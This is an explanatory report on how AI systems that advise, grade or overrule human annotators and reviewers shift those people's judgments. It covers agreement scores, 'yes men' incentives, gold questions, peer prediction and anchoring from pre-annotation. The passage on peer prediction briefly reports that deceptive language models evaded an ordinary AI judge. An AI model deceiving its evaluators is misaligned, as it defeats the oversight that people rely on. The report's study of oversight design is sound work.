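# How Human Overseers Change Their Judgments When AI Scores Their Oversight

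## What it means for an AI to score a human overseer

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch what AI systems do and step in when something goes wrong. These people include raters who compare a chatbot's answers and radiologists who check software that marks suspect regions on a scan. This report calls them "overseers", and also uses the term for sports officials and judges, who do similar work when they assess other people's conduct. AI systems have begun to check overseers by advising them before they decide, grading their decisions, or overruling them. People tend to behave differently when they know they are being measured, which social scientists call reactivity, and this can improve or damage their work.

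In *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (29 June 2026), Scale AI, a US company that supplies training data to AI laboratories, describes how it uses AI to check its annotators' work. The annotators rank model responses or rewrite flawed answers on a platform called Outlier. A system called Archie passes every annotation to AI agents, which compare it with the project's quality rules. Human experts set the standards and handle edge cases. To keep the agents' verdicts close to human ones, an automatic procedure repeatedly revises their prompts and tests them against a set of ideal examples.

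Other agents assess the contributor by estimating how likely it is that a language model wrote the response, looking for behaviour that suggests low effort, and filtering out gibberish. Another model uses a person's background, skills and past work on Outlier to choose which projects to offer them. In the company's example, a computer science graduate might start with basic coding evaluations and move up to more complex projects as they demonstrate their ability.

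This description and its headline figures all come from Scale AI itself. The company states that the laboratories it works with accept 97% of its data on the first pass, and that Archie must match expert human reviewers before deployment. The 97% figure measures customer acceptance, and a customer can accept a wrong label without noticing. The company gives no test set or error rates for the comparison with experts. It also does not report how often a contributor was right and Archie wrong, or whether contributors judge differently once they know that Archie will check them.

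Outsiders have looked mostly at working conditions. Carrer (2026), in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati*, summarised a report based on 35 interviews, in which the research groups DiPLab and Reversing.Works found that an automated system allocates Outlier's tasks using data on performance and behaviour. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, described Outlier's screen-monitoring notice of August 2026, under which automated detections can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single screen capture. The monitoring tool covers only some projects. Scale AI rejects the privacy complaints that the campaign group noyb filed against it in October 2026, and no regulator has found wrongdoing. These sources don't show that contributors lose work for disagreeing with an AI's verdict on an annotation. But automated assessments on the platform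 can affect contributors' income, which gives them a reason to care about the results. The pattern extends beyond one company. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, drew on more than 35 expert interviews to describe how algorithmic management affects the pay, workload and evaluation of data workers.

### Four arrangements

An AI can enter an overseer's work at several points, and the effect on the person depends on which.

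AI advice comes before the judgment. The annotator sees a suggested label and accepts or changes it. In a 410-person experiment reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), suggestions from a language model made annotators more confident but not faster, and shifted the overall distribution of labels towards the model's.

Feedback on a draft arrives after the person has formed a view but while they can still change it. In July 2025, Scale AI described such a tool for PhD-level reasoning problems. Two language models solve the problem separately, then debate if they disagree with each other or with the contributor's solution. A third model acts as judge. The contributor sees a summary of possible mistakes, but not the correct answer. By the company's count, 15% of contributors engaged with the suggestions, and 87% of those replaced a wrong answer with the right one. There was no control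 group, and contributors chose whether to engage. The company also doesn't report how many contributors gave up a right answer after a mistaken warning.

Automated review happens after the human has judged, and it can correct or overturn the result, as camera systems now do with calls by tennis and baseball officials. Data companies use this kind of review as a filter. NeurIPS's *Scaling Data Quality in the Era of LLMs* outlines how Toloka, another annotation platform, combines AI agents with human checkers. When Scale AI put its debating models just before the final human review, the share of items that the last reviewer flagged fell from 9% to 1%. The company interprets the drop as fewer errors getting through. It may be right, but the flag rate alone cannot rule out that the reviewer relaxed because a machine had already checked the batch.

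In the remaining arrangement, the AI scores the overseer across many items, and someone acts on that record. The AI need not show the overseer anything or change any label. *Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, well-documented case in which more than 40 university students helped build a dataset of car advertisements. The students matched phrases in each advertisement to entries in the car's catalogue of features. A Gemini model then redid all 5,440 matching records, and the researchers scored how closely each of 44 annotator identities agreed with the AI. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

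The researchers had preregistered a rule that flagged people only if they agreed poorly with both the model and other students. It flagged nobody, because few records had two human annotators. So the researchers removed two identities based on agreement with the model alone. One was a pilot session with a kappa of 0.03 over six records, and the other was an annotator with a kappa of 0.23 over 24. Two humans typically reached about 0.64. A manual check of every affected record supported the decision. The annotators had misread the task, and one phrase, "Alarm", had been linked to a power socket and a steering wheel. The researchers replaced these labels with the model's, and agreement between humans and the model across the dataset rose from 0.687 to 0.693. Removing the people who agreed least with the model made some rise almost inevitable. Agreement among the humans did not change.

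The model scored the students after they had finished, so the scores can hardly have changed how they worked. A score could change how people work if they can see it or know it will decide next week's assignments. The project also shows how easily advice, scoring and replacement can be combined. An earlier model gave a form of advice by helping to rank the candidate lists the students chose from. The later model graded the students, and for 30 records it replaced their judgment.

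### Advice changes beliefs, scores change incentives

AI advice and AI scoring both influence human judgment, but the difference between them matters a good deal to anyone designing a pipeline. Advice changes what people know, whereas a score gives them an incentive to report some judgments over others.

Suppose a reviewer is 70% sure that an answer contains a factual error, then sees that the AI has passed it. If the AI is right 80% of the time on good and bad answers alike, and its mistakes are independent of hers, then by Bayes' rule her confidence should fall to about 37%, and she can honestly pass the answer. Now suppose she never sees the AI's verdict, but her pay depends on matching it, and she has learned that the AI usually passes answers of this kind. She will do better by passing this one too, even though she is still 70% sure that it contains an error.

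The dataset records the same label whether the overseer receives the AI's advice or is scored on agreeing with it. A label given after advice combines her evidence with the AI's, but a label given under the agreement score holds only her guess about the AI and loses whatever she noticed in the answer.

Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes call centres where the software produced much the same assessments of calls but employers used them differently. Some used them purely for coaching, while others fed them into performance evaluations. Coached workers could put the feedback in context and adopt what made sense. In evaluations that context was often missing, and the result felt arbitrary. These are workers' accounts of their jobs, with no measurement of whether service got worse, but they fit the distinction between coaching and evaluation. Incentives can also do harm without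 an AI scorer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI output among the things that undermine oversight.

Advice from an AI can cause automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or its failure to flag a problem, despite evidence that it is wrong. For example, a radiologist may skim the parts of a scan that the software left unmarked. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) identifies this over-reliance as a central criticism of human oversight because it leaves erroneous and unfair outputs undetected. Under time pressure, it can lead to what *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) calls a rubber-stamp effect. Advice can also cause anchoring, in which a first value or answer pulls a later judgment toward it. Anchoring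 doesn't require any particular trust in machines, since a colleague's estimate can anchor people too. Both biases weaken if the overseer commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. This precaution doesn't stop an agreement score from influencing her, because she can learn to predict the AI's verdict without seeing it.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold between them

An overseer can err by passing something they should have flagged (a miss) or by flagging something they should have passed (a false alarm). Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person tells bad items from good ones, from the threshold, which is how much evidence the person requires before flagging.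 A plain error count doesn't distinguish between the two.

Suppose that each item leaves a reviewer with an impression of how bad it looks, and that the impressions from good items and from bad items form two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The threshold is the point beyond which she flags. Her flagging rates are enough to work out d′:

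d′ = z(share of bad items flagged) − z(share of good items flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A reviewer who flags 80% of bad items and 20% of good ones has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68. An AI scorer then starts marking her down for flags that don't match its own, and she becomes more cautious, flagging 60% of bad items and 7.7% of good ones. Her d′ is now 0.25 − (−1.43), which is still 1.68. She can tell good from bad just as well as before, but she needs more evidence before she flags an item, so she misses 40% of bad items instead of 20%.

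The effect on total errors depends on how common bad items are, as two batches of 1,000 show:

| Batch | Reviewer | Misses | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 bad, 500 good | Before | 100 | 100 | 200 (20%) |
| 500 bad, 500 good | Cautious | 200 | 39 | 239 (about 24%) |
| 100 bad, 900 good | Before | 20 | 180 | 200 (20%) |
| 100 bad, 900 good | Cautious | 40 | 69 | 109 (about 11%) |

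With equal numbers of good and bad items, caution makes her less accurate overall. When only one item in ten is bad, caution makes her much more accurate, even though she misses twice as many bad items as before. A manager who looked only at accuracy would think she had improved. In this second batch, caution adds 20 misses and removes 111 false alarms, so it does more harm than good only if a miss is more than about five and a half times as harmful as a false alarm. A missed spelling mistake is surely below that threshold, but a missed dangerous medical answer may be far above it.

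AI reviewers, like human ones, can catch more errors simply by flagging more answers. Scale AI reports that its debating models caught 82% of wrong answers in its most advanced dataset, compared with 23% for a single model. Across its tests, debate also raised the share of correct answers wrongly flagged, by an average of 29 percentage points, so some of the gain may come from more flagging rather than a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Scale AI judges that catching more errors is worth the extra false alarms.

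### What counts as worse oversight

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm from the AI system less likely and less severe. In a pipeline that handles thousands of items, it is easier to measure the catch rate, which is the share of the AI's mistakes that the human overseer notices and corrects. Oversight has become worse if the catch rate falls or if the balance between misses and false alarms shifts in a harmful direction. False alarms matter because an overseer could catch every mistake by rejecting everything. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) calls the two failures undercorrection, where an annotator leaves a wrong AI label in place, and overcorrection, where the annotator changes a correct one.

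Lower agreement with the AI does not by itself mean worse oversight. Suppose an AI labels 1,000 items as good or bad and gets 100 wrong. An overseer who accepts every label has an agreement score of 100% but catches none of the errors. A second overseer who corrects 60 of the errors and wrongly overturns 18 correct labels has an agreement score of 92.2% and leaves 58 errors in the data instead of 100. A perfect overseer, who corrects all 100 errors and changes nothing else, would have the lowest score of the three, 90%.

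Agreement is still somewhat informative. In the car project, very low agreement exposed two sets of records in which people had misunderstood the task. But Ventirozos and colleagues found that even pairs of students chose exactly the same catalogue entries only 52.5% of the time. Ordinary disagreement is therefore common, and a score cannot distinguish it from real failures without an outside reference. One such reference is the gold question, an item with an answer established in advance that the organisers mix into the work to test the overseer. Gold questions can reveal the catch rate only if they include items that the AI gets wrong and someone settled the answers without copying them from the AI.

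## Choosing what the overseer's score rewards

An agreement score is an attractive way to grade an overseer when the AI is usually right and nobody has time to establish the correct answers. It takes little effort, covers every item, and usually gives careless overseers low marks. But it can reward the overseer for reporting something she doesn't believe, and how often it does so depends on how accurate the AI is.

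Suppose a reviewer has read a post and is 80% sure that it breaks a rule. She can't see the AI's verdict, but she has worked alongside it long enough to know its habits. It flags only 40% of violations of this kind, perhaps because they rely on slang, and it also flags 5% of clean posts. If her impression of the post tells her nothing more about how the AI will react to it, the chance that the AI flags it is

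0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.33

The overseer will match the AI 33% of the time if she flags the post as a violation and 67% of the time if she passes it. If her score were based on the correct answer, flagging would be scored as right 80% of the time and passing 20% of the time.

Becoming more certain doesn't change her best move. Even if she were completely sure of the violation, the AI would flag it only 40% of the time. In general, let a be the share of such violations that the AI flags, b the share of clean items it flags, and p her own probability that the item is a violation. Flagging pays when pa + (1 − p)b is more than one half, which means that p must exceed (0.5 − b)/(a − b). With b at 5%, her threshold depends on the AI's ability as follows:

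| Share of such violations the AI flags | How sure she must be before flagging pays |
|---|---|
| 90% | 53% |
| 70% | 69% |
| 60% | 82% |
| 40% | Flagging never pays |

Where the AI is good, the agreement score rewards almost the same threshold as a plain accuracy score, which rewards a threshold of 50%. The distortion grows as the AI gets worse, so it is largest for the violations that most need a human check.

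The score also stops rewarding careful reading. Once the reviewer knows that passing slang posts is always more likely to match the AI's verdict, she can pass them on sight and score as well as if she had studied each one. But she has to know the AI's habits to do this. A newcomer who never learns which of her judgments matched may have no better guide to the AI's verdict than her own opinion, so the agreement score still rewards her for honest work. Item-by-item feedback removes that incentive by showing her which judgments matched.

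### The economics of "yes men"

Economists studied this problem long before anyone used AI to grade people. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, modelled firms in which a supervisor's subjective judgment determines a worker's pay. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a manager who needs to estimate some quantity, such as the best value for a design parameter. The harder a worker investigates it, the more accurate his estimate becomes. The manager has a noisier estimate of her own. Nobody will ever learn the true value, so she can reward effort only by paying him more the closer his report comes to her estimate.

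This works as long as he has no idea what she thinks, because his best guess at her estimate is then his own best estimate of the truth. If he learns something about her opinion, the two can differ. Suppose his evidence points to 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and her estimate scatters around the truth with a standard deviation of 20. He then hears a rumour that her estimate is about 80, and the rumour's error has a standard deviation of 10. If all these errors follow bell curves, the rumour moves his best estimate of the truth to about 97 and his best forecast of her estimate to about 83. If his pay depends on how close he comes to her estimate, he will report 83. She can't correct for the shift unless she knows what he heard.

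Paying workers more for matching their manager's view makes them work harder, but it also leads them to shade their reports toward that view. Prendergast showed that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay and accept less effort in return for honest reports. The desire to conform makes the firm less efficient even when workers don't mind risk. It also tends to centralise decisions, which makes sense if reports from below carry less information.

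An AI scorer can take the manager's place in this model, with two differences. A manager can protect herself by keeping her opinion secret until the report is in, as the blog post recommends, but hiding an AI's verdict helps less because the overseer can learn its patterns from earlier items. A manager can also discount flattery, while a formula that scores agreement does not. In *Ingratiation*, a laboratory experiment by Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2014), some participants could change their stated opinions after learning the opinion of the person who would assign their payoffs. Conformity was common and was rewarded, but less so when everyone knew that opinions could be strategic. Research on accountability has similarly found that people shift toward the known views of their audience, and some employers also penalize people for departing from an algorithm.

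Real managers often make their opinions known, although the model implies that they should hide them. The blog post suggests that this is because managers have bosses too, who judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. Similarly, if an annotation company's customers treat human–AI agreement as a sign of quality, a project manager has a reason to tell reviewers how the AI usually rules. This is speculation, but it would be easy to check by reading a project's training materials.

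Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) challenged Prendergast's trade-off in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, arguing that an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can secure both full effort and truthful reports. If they are right, incentive pay can work as long as it doesn't reward closeness to the boss's opinion. Nyman and Cummins (2007), in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, found that competition for promotion can also produce conformity, particularly when the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives later to correct it. Annotation often fits that description, since most labels are never checked later. One remedy they propose is to have a committee evaluate employees, so that no single supervisor's opinion counts for much. A panel of AI scorers would be a poor substitute if the models shared the same blind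 spots.

Rewarding accuracy removes the motive to flatter, but it doesn't guarantee effort. In the model in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013), the worker gains only if the firm's final estimate is close to the true value. Telling him what the manager already knows can still make him work less, because his own research then matters less to the outcome. Sharing strengthens his incentives only if it makes his research much easier. The better the manager's information, the less she should share, because he is more tempted to rely on precise information.

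### When the AI is the better judge

One could argue that conforming to the AI's judgments does no harm if the AI is more accurate than the reviewers it scores, because copying it would make their own judgments more accurate.

Suppose an AI misses 100 of 1,000 violations, and the pipeline flags an item if either the AI or the reviewer flags it. A reviewer who works independently catches 60 of the 100, so 40 get through. A reviewer who has learned to follow the AI catches only 20, so 80 get through. If both reviewers also flag everything the AI caught, measured agreement with the AI rises from 94% to 98% even though twice as many violations get through.

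The reviewer need not be anywhere near as good as the AI for this to hold. Suppose the independent reviewer catches 60% of all violations, whether or not the AI has caught them, and the conforming reviewer flags the AI's 900 plus 20 others:

| | Independent reviewer | Conforming reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Violations she catches herself | 600 | 920 |
| Agreement with the AI | 58% | 98% |
| Violations that get past both | 40 | 80 |

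Conforming to the AI has made the overseer far more accurate individually, but it has made the pipeline worse because she was valuable for making different mistakes from the AI.

The reply is correct if the pipeline keeps only the human's label, since the independent reviewer would then let through 400 violations and the conforming reviewer would let through 80. But the AI alone would let through 100, so the company would be paying for a full human review to catch 20 more violations.

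Independent review also adds false alarms. If the same batch contains 9,000 clean items and the independent reviewer wrongly flags 2% of them, she adds as many as 180 false alarms along with the 40 extra catches. At 180 false alarms, this is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 4.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. The 60% catch rate on the AI's misses may also be too high, since items that are hard for an AI are often hard for people.

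### Revising after every "fail"

People learn an AI's habits from constant feedback, which commercial checking systems can supply. Toloka's *LLM QA* describes a checker that runs on every submission to the company's annotation platform. A separate AI agent handles each quality criterion. It receives the task, the annotator's work and the project's guidelines, and it can open web pages, view images or run code. It returns "pass", "fail" or, when a link is broken or a guideline is too ambiguous to apply, "unable to verify". The annotator then receives questions that point her to the suspect part of her work without stating the error.

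Toloka tested the checker on more than 300 real submissions from over 20 projects. It chose hard cases, including ones on which human reviewers would typically disagree, and its senior reviewers set the correct verdicts. Of the checker's "fail" verdicts, 75.6% were correct (precision), and it failed 79.5% of the submissions that should have failed (recall). For "pass" verdicts, precision was 92.2% and recall was 89.9%.

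Out of 100 "fail" verdicts, about 76 fall on faulty submissions and 24 on good ones. If annotators revise after every "fail", and revision repairs 60% of the faulty submissions and spoils 30% of the good ones, it fixes about 45 and ruins about 7. Obeying every verdict therefore probably improves the data. It would do net harm only if revision spoiled good work at more than three times the rate at which it repaired bad work. Still, annotators who left good submissions unchanged would have saved those 7, and a score that counts passes rewards them for revising instead. The checker also misses some faults. If 76 correct "fail" verdicts represent 79.5% of the faulty submissions, there were about 95 in all, and roughly 20 did not receive a "fail". Annotators may reasonably conclude that work of that kind is acceptable.

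The checker should make fewer mistakes per item on ordinary work, because the items are easier, but its "fail" verdicts could still be less trustworthy because faults are rarer. Judging by Toloka's figures, the checker failed roughly one good submission in ten. At that rate, if 50 of 1,000 submissions were faulty, it would give about 40 correct "fail" verdicts and 95 mistaken ones. Anyone using such a system should measure how often its "fail" verdicts are correct on a random sample of their own work before telling annotators to act on them.

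Toloka accepts the lower precision because it considers passing bad work worse than sending good work to a human reviewer. That reasoning is sound when a "fail" leads to a second human opinion, but weaker when the annotator revises the answer instead, since nobody may check whether the original was right. Toloka presents the feedback as coaching, but doesn't report how often annotators abandon a correct answer or whether the verdicts affect their pay.

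### Gold questions

A score can reward the truth only if it draws on a source of truth other than the AI for at least a sample of items. Gold questions, whose correct answers are already known, provide that source. If the reviewer can't tell which items are gold, her best policy is to treat every item as if it could be gold, so she will flag an item when she is 80% sure it is a violation.

The payments can also set her threshold for flagging. Let p be the probability she assigns to an item being a violation, v the reward for flagging a gold violation, and c the reward for passing a clean gold item. Flagging has the higher expected reward when pv exceeds (1 − p)c, or equivalently when p exceeds c/(v + c). Equal rewards give a threshold of 50%. If catching a violation earns nine times as much as passing a clean item, she should flag anything she thinks is more than 10% likely to be a violation.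 A reviewer who notices that most gold items are violations also has a reason to flag more.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied gold questions for preference annotation, in which people choose the better of two AI responses. They argue that a good gold question has a clear answer and looks like the rest of the work, because an annotator who can spot the gold questions will save her effort for them. They recommend a few tens of questions, up to about a hundred, because a small set is easier to game. To find candidates, they used a reward model, an AI trained to predict which response people will prefer, and selected the pairs on which it was most certain. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model agreed with more than 90% of the recorded preferences among the tenth of pairs on which it was most certain.

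They then recruited 90 people on Prolific, a platform for finding research participants. Each person judged which of two responses was safer on nine items. Two of the items were gold, and participants who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For half the participants, the gold items looked like all the others. For the other half, the same items carried an instruction to choose a particular response. When the gold items were disguised, people who passed were 92.2% accurate on the other seven items and people who failed were 81.1% accurate. When the gold items carried the instruction, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

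Disguised questions therefore separated careful from careless annotators somewhat better, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7. But with seven items, 11 points is less than one answer per person. Every group in the experiment had gold questions, so the results can't show that gold questions made anyone more careful. The seven ordinary items also had fairly clear answers, which real preference data often lacks.

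The selection method has a more serious weakness when used to test people who oversee an AI. It picks the questions on which an AI is most confident, so the AI will be wrong on few of them, and a reviewer could pass by predicting its answers. Where the AI is confident but wrong, the test would penalise a reviewer who noticed the error. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts filter the candidate questions afterwards. Experts who find a confident mistake would help most by correcting the answer and keeping the question.

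### Expert checks and repeated items

An earlier paper from a related team, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), raises doubts about the usual alternative, in which an expert rechecks a sample of each person's work. It assumes that an annotator gives proper attention to a share η of the items and flips a coin on the rest. If an expert labels the same items, the chance that the two agree is (1 + cη)/2, where c is close to 1 when the choices are clear and the expert and annotator see them the same way, and close to 0 when most choices are toss-ups.

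With c at 0.2, a fully attentive annotator agrees with the expert 60% of the time, and one who attends to only 80% of the items agrees 58% of the time. Using agreement alone to tell them apart, with less than a 10% chance of error in either direction, would take about 4,000 checked items. A better test can need fewer, but Liu and colleagues estimated how clear-cut the choices were in four real datasets and found that even an ideal test would need between 100 and 500 items per annotator on three of them. The fourth had clearer choices and needed far fewer. They consider checking 100 to 500 items infeasible for an annotator who labels 1,000 a week, because a company that could afford it might as well have the experts do the labelling, and would then need a way to assess the experts.

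One proposal is to give annotators some items twice and check whether their answers match. An attentive annotator should nearly always give the same answer, even on a matter of taste. If attentive annotators contradict themselves 1% of the time, the match rate is 99% for the fully attentive annotator and about 89% for the one who attends to 80% of the items. Around 35 repeated items are enough to tell the two annotators apart with the same reliability.

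The saving depends heavily on the assumption that careless people answer at random. An annotator who always chooses the longer response will be consistent, and so will one who always gives the answer they expect from the AI. Repeated items can therefore detect inattention but not conformity. People may also recognise a repeated item and remember their earlier answer. Liu and colleagues tested the scheme with calculations and simulations based on real preference data, so nobody yet knows how annotators would adapt to it.

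Their pessimism about experts applies mainly to questions of taste. Questions about rule violations usually have clearer answers, which raises c and lowers the number of checks needed. Experts should see the cases where the reviewer and the AI disagree, since one of them must be wrong, and also a random sample of the cases where they agree. If experts saw only the disagreements, a reviewer could avoid being checked by agreeing with the AI, and violations that both missed would never be found.

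Once a company has a measure, it can tie pay to it with a fixed bonus for reaching a threshold, which is the simplest scheme, or with pay that rises steadily with the share of checks passed. Liu and colleagues compare both with an ideal in which the company can observe attention directly. With n checks, the bonus falls short of the ideal by an amount proportional to 1/√(n log n), and rising pay by an amount proportional to 1/n. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its former size under the bonus and to 25% under rising pay.

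The bonus does worse because annotators reduce their effort until they score only just above the threshold. Bad luck can then make them miss the bonus, and people who dislike risk want compensation for that. If annotators didn't mind risk, the two schemes would do equally well. However, the gold-question paper points out that steady pay gives the company less precise control over how careful annotators choose to be. Neither scheme can make up for a bad measure. Steady pay for agreeing with an AI, for example, would only make annotators better at predicting the AI's answers.

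### Paying people for informing about their peers

Peer prediction is meant for work in which nobody can supply correct answers, even for a sample. It scores a person by how much her answer helps to predict someone else's. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted for evaluating language models, a predictor first estimates the probability of a peer's answer without seeing hers, then estimates it again after seeing hers. Her score is

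log P(peer's answer, given hers) − log P(peer's answer)

Peer prediction differs from rewarding a reviewer for agreeing with her peer. Suppose 15% of items are violations and each reviewer judges 80% of both violations and clean items correctly. Reviewers then flag 29% of items overall. When one reviewer judges an item to be a violation, there is a 45% chance that her peer flags it too. If she were rewarded for agreement, she would pass the item, since the peer probably will. Under peer prediction, using natural logarithms, her flag scores about 0.44 if the peer also flags the item and -0.25 if the peer doesn't, for an average of 0.06. Passing the item would score -0.07 on average. Flagging scores higher because it correctly raises the predictor's estimate of the chance that the peer flags the item from 29% to 45%, even though the peer is still more likely to pass it.

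Honest answers from everyone form an equilibrium, because nobody gains by lying when the others are honest. This equilibrium also gives the highest average score of any. The classical proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed, which is unrealistic for people with different backgrounds. Qiu and colleagues proved that the result holds approximately without that assumption, provided that there are many participants and predictors, all from the same varied population.

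The experiments used language models of widely different sizes as both participants and predictors. Peer prediction could distinguish honest from deceptive answers even when the predictor was more than 100 times smaller than the model it scored. An ordinary AI judge did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. The result is encouraging for using a weak scorer on a stronger participant, but it is little evidence of how human raters would behave, since they may not understand a logarithmic score well enough to respond to it as the theory requires.

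The method also breaks down if reviewers consult the same AI. Their copied answers then predict one another very well, so copying earns a high score. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) addresses the problem of judging crowd work when some of it comes from language models. A possible fix is to give the predictor the AI's answer at the start and pay each reviewer only for what her answer adds to the prediction. A copied answer would earn nothing, while a reviewer who noticed something the AI had missed could still earn a reward if her peers noticed it too. The company has to know which AI its reviewers are consulting for this to work.

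## Showing annotators the AI's label before they choose their own

An AI's answer can change a person's label even when her pay doesn't depend on matching it. Many projects now show annotators an AI's label on every item, a practice known as pre-annotation. Anchoring may lead an annotator to choose a different label than she would have chosen alone. If three labels could reasonably fit a quote, she will probably consider the suggested one first and stop there if it seems good enough. She may also accept the suggestion because that usually takes one click, while correcting it may require a search. Suggestions also affect where people look. For example, a radiologist might skim the unmarked parts of a scan.

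### Suggestions pull labels toward the model

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had Prolific annotators label 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators could apply any of 20 labels, such as "family and friends" or "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. The control group saw only the quote. A second group also saw a line of text listing tags suggested by GPT-4, and a third saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI. A fourth group saw the suggested labels already highlighted in the interface. The researchers repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. They also tested GPT-4's text suggestions against a control group on 200 quotes from Boston residents' conversations about their city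 before the 2021 mayoral election.

The figures here come from the preprint, which reports 410 annotators, though the published version of July 2025 reports 350. Seven groups that each label 200 quotes five times, at 20 quotes per person, would need exactly 350 people, so the higher count may include people who finished only part of their task.

Annotators who saw suggestions took longer. On the New York quotes, unassisted annotators took 54 seconds per quote, compared with 66 for those who saw highlighted labels, 78 or 79 for those who saw GPT-4's text suggestions, and 91 for those who saw Llama's. On the Boston quotes, annotators took 72 seconds without suggestions and 84 with them. The assisted groups spent some of the extra time answering an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted annotators generally felt more confident, but on the New York quotes they failed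 the built-in comprehension checks about as often as unassisted annotators did.

Annotators' labels changed a great deal when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. The majority vote included 40% of the labels GPT-4 proposed when annotators didn't see them, and between 81% and 87% when they did. Disclosing that the suggestions came from AI changed this by a few points at most. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted them. Much of this agreement came from showing everyone the same suggestions, which matters because researchers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of reliable data.

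Such shifts can change what a study concludes. Annotators in the control group applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 of 200 quotes, making it the least common of the personal motives for health decisions. Annotators who saw GPT-4's text suggestions applied it to 19, which tied it for second most common. GPT-4 had applied that label to only 12 quotes. Annotators may have started using it more freely after seeing it suggested a few times.

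### Measuring a model against labels it suggested

Researchers often use human labels to test how accurate a model is. If the annotators saw that model's suggestions, the test is partly circular. Schroeder and colleagues measured the effect with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the model's labels were right with how many of the right labels it found:

| Label | GPT-4's F1 against unassisted labels | GPT-4's F1 against labels made with its suggestions |
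|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Discussion of post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |

GPT-4 itself had not changed between the two columns. Llama's average also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when the labels came from people who had seen its suggestions.

Some of the rise could be because the labels got better. The quotes had no expert answers, and unassisted annotators agreed only weakly or moderately, so their majority vote was a noisy standard. Scoring GPT-4 against the labels people made with Llama's suggestions could test this. If GPT-4 did equally well there, the suggestions had probably helped annotators find better answers, but if it did much worse, annotators had mostly copied whichever model they saw.

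Contaminated labels can also put models in the wrong order. Suppose that model A sorts items into good and bad and is right about 80% of them. Reviewers correct half of its mistakes and change nothing else, which leaves 10% of the reference labels wrong. If models B and C make their mistakes independently of A's, the test gives these results:

| Model | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
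| A, which suggested the labels | 80% | 90% |
| B | 80% | 74% |
| C | 90% | 82% |

C is the most accurate model, but A appears to be because it gets credit for each of its mistakes that the reviewers left in place. B and C lose marks on those items when they are right. Adding more reviewers who see the same suggestions won't solve this, because they will tend to make the same errors. A random sample labeled by people who see no suggestions is a fairer test, even if it is much smaller.

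### When disagreeing takes more work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested how people review suggestions when there is a right answer. They asked 2,784 people on Prolific to each check ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the figures, imitating errors that language models make.

The researchers randomly varied three things. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to reject it. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether first impressions lasted. Half of the participants could also earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The researchers then measured performance on the remaining seven figures, four of which were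 wrong.

People who had to enter the correct value missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but that difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. The abstract mentions only the missed errors, but given the full results, these people seem to have had a higher threshold for rejecting a figure. When the AI is rarely wrong, a higher threshold can raise accuracy even though more errors get through, as with the cautious reviewer described earlier. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge a figure and another correct it.

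Neither the first three figures nor the bonus had a clear effect. Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a six-question survey about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like the more favourable half, which suggests that ordinary annotators may lean toward trusting the AI. The researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so persuading annotators to be more sceptical might not have the same effect.

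The catch rate also depended on the kind of error. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented values and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Because every group saw suggestions, the experiment did not measure how many of those errors people would have made on their own. It does show that a high catch rate on simple slips is a poor guide to the catch rate on harder errors.

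### The case for showing earlier judgments

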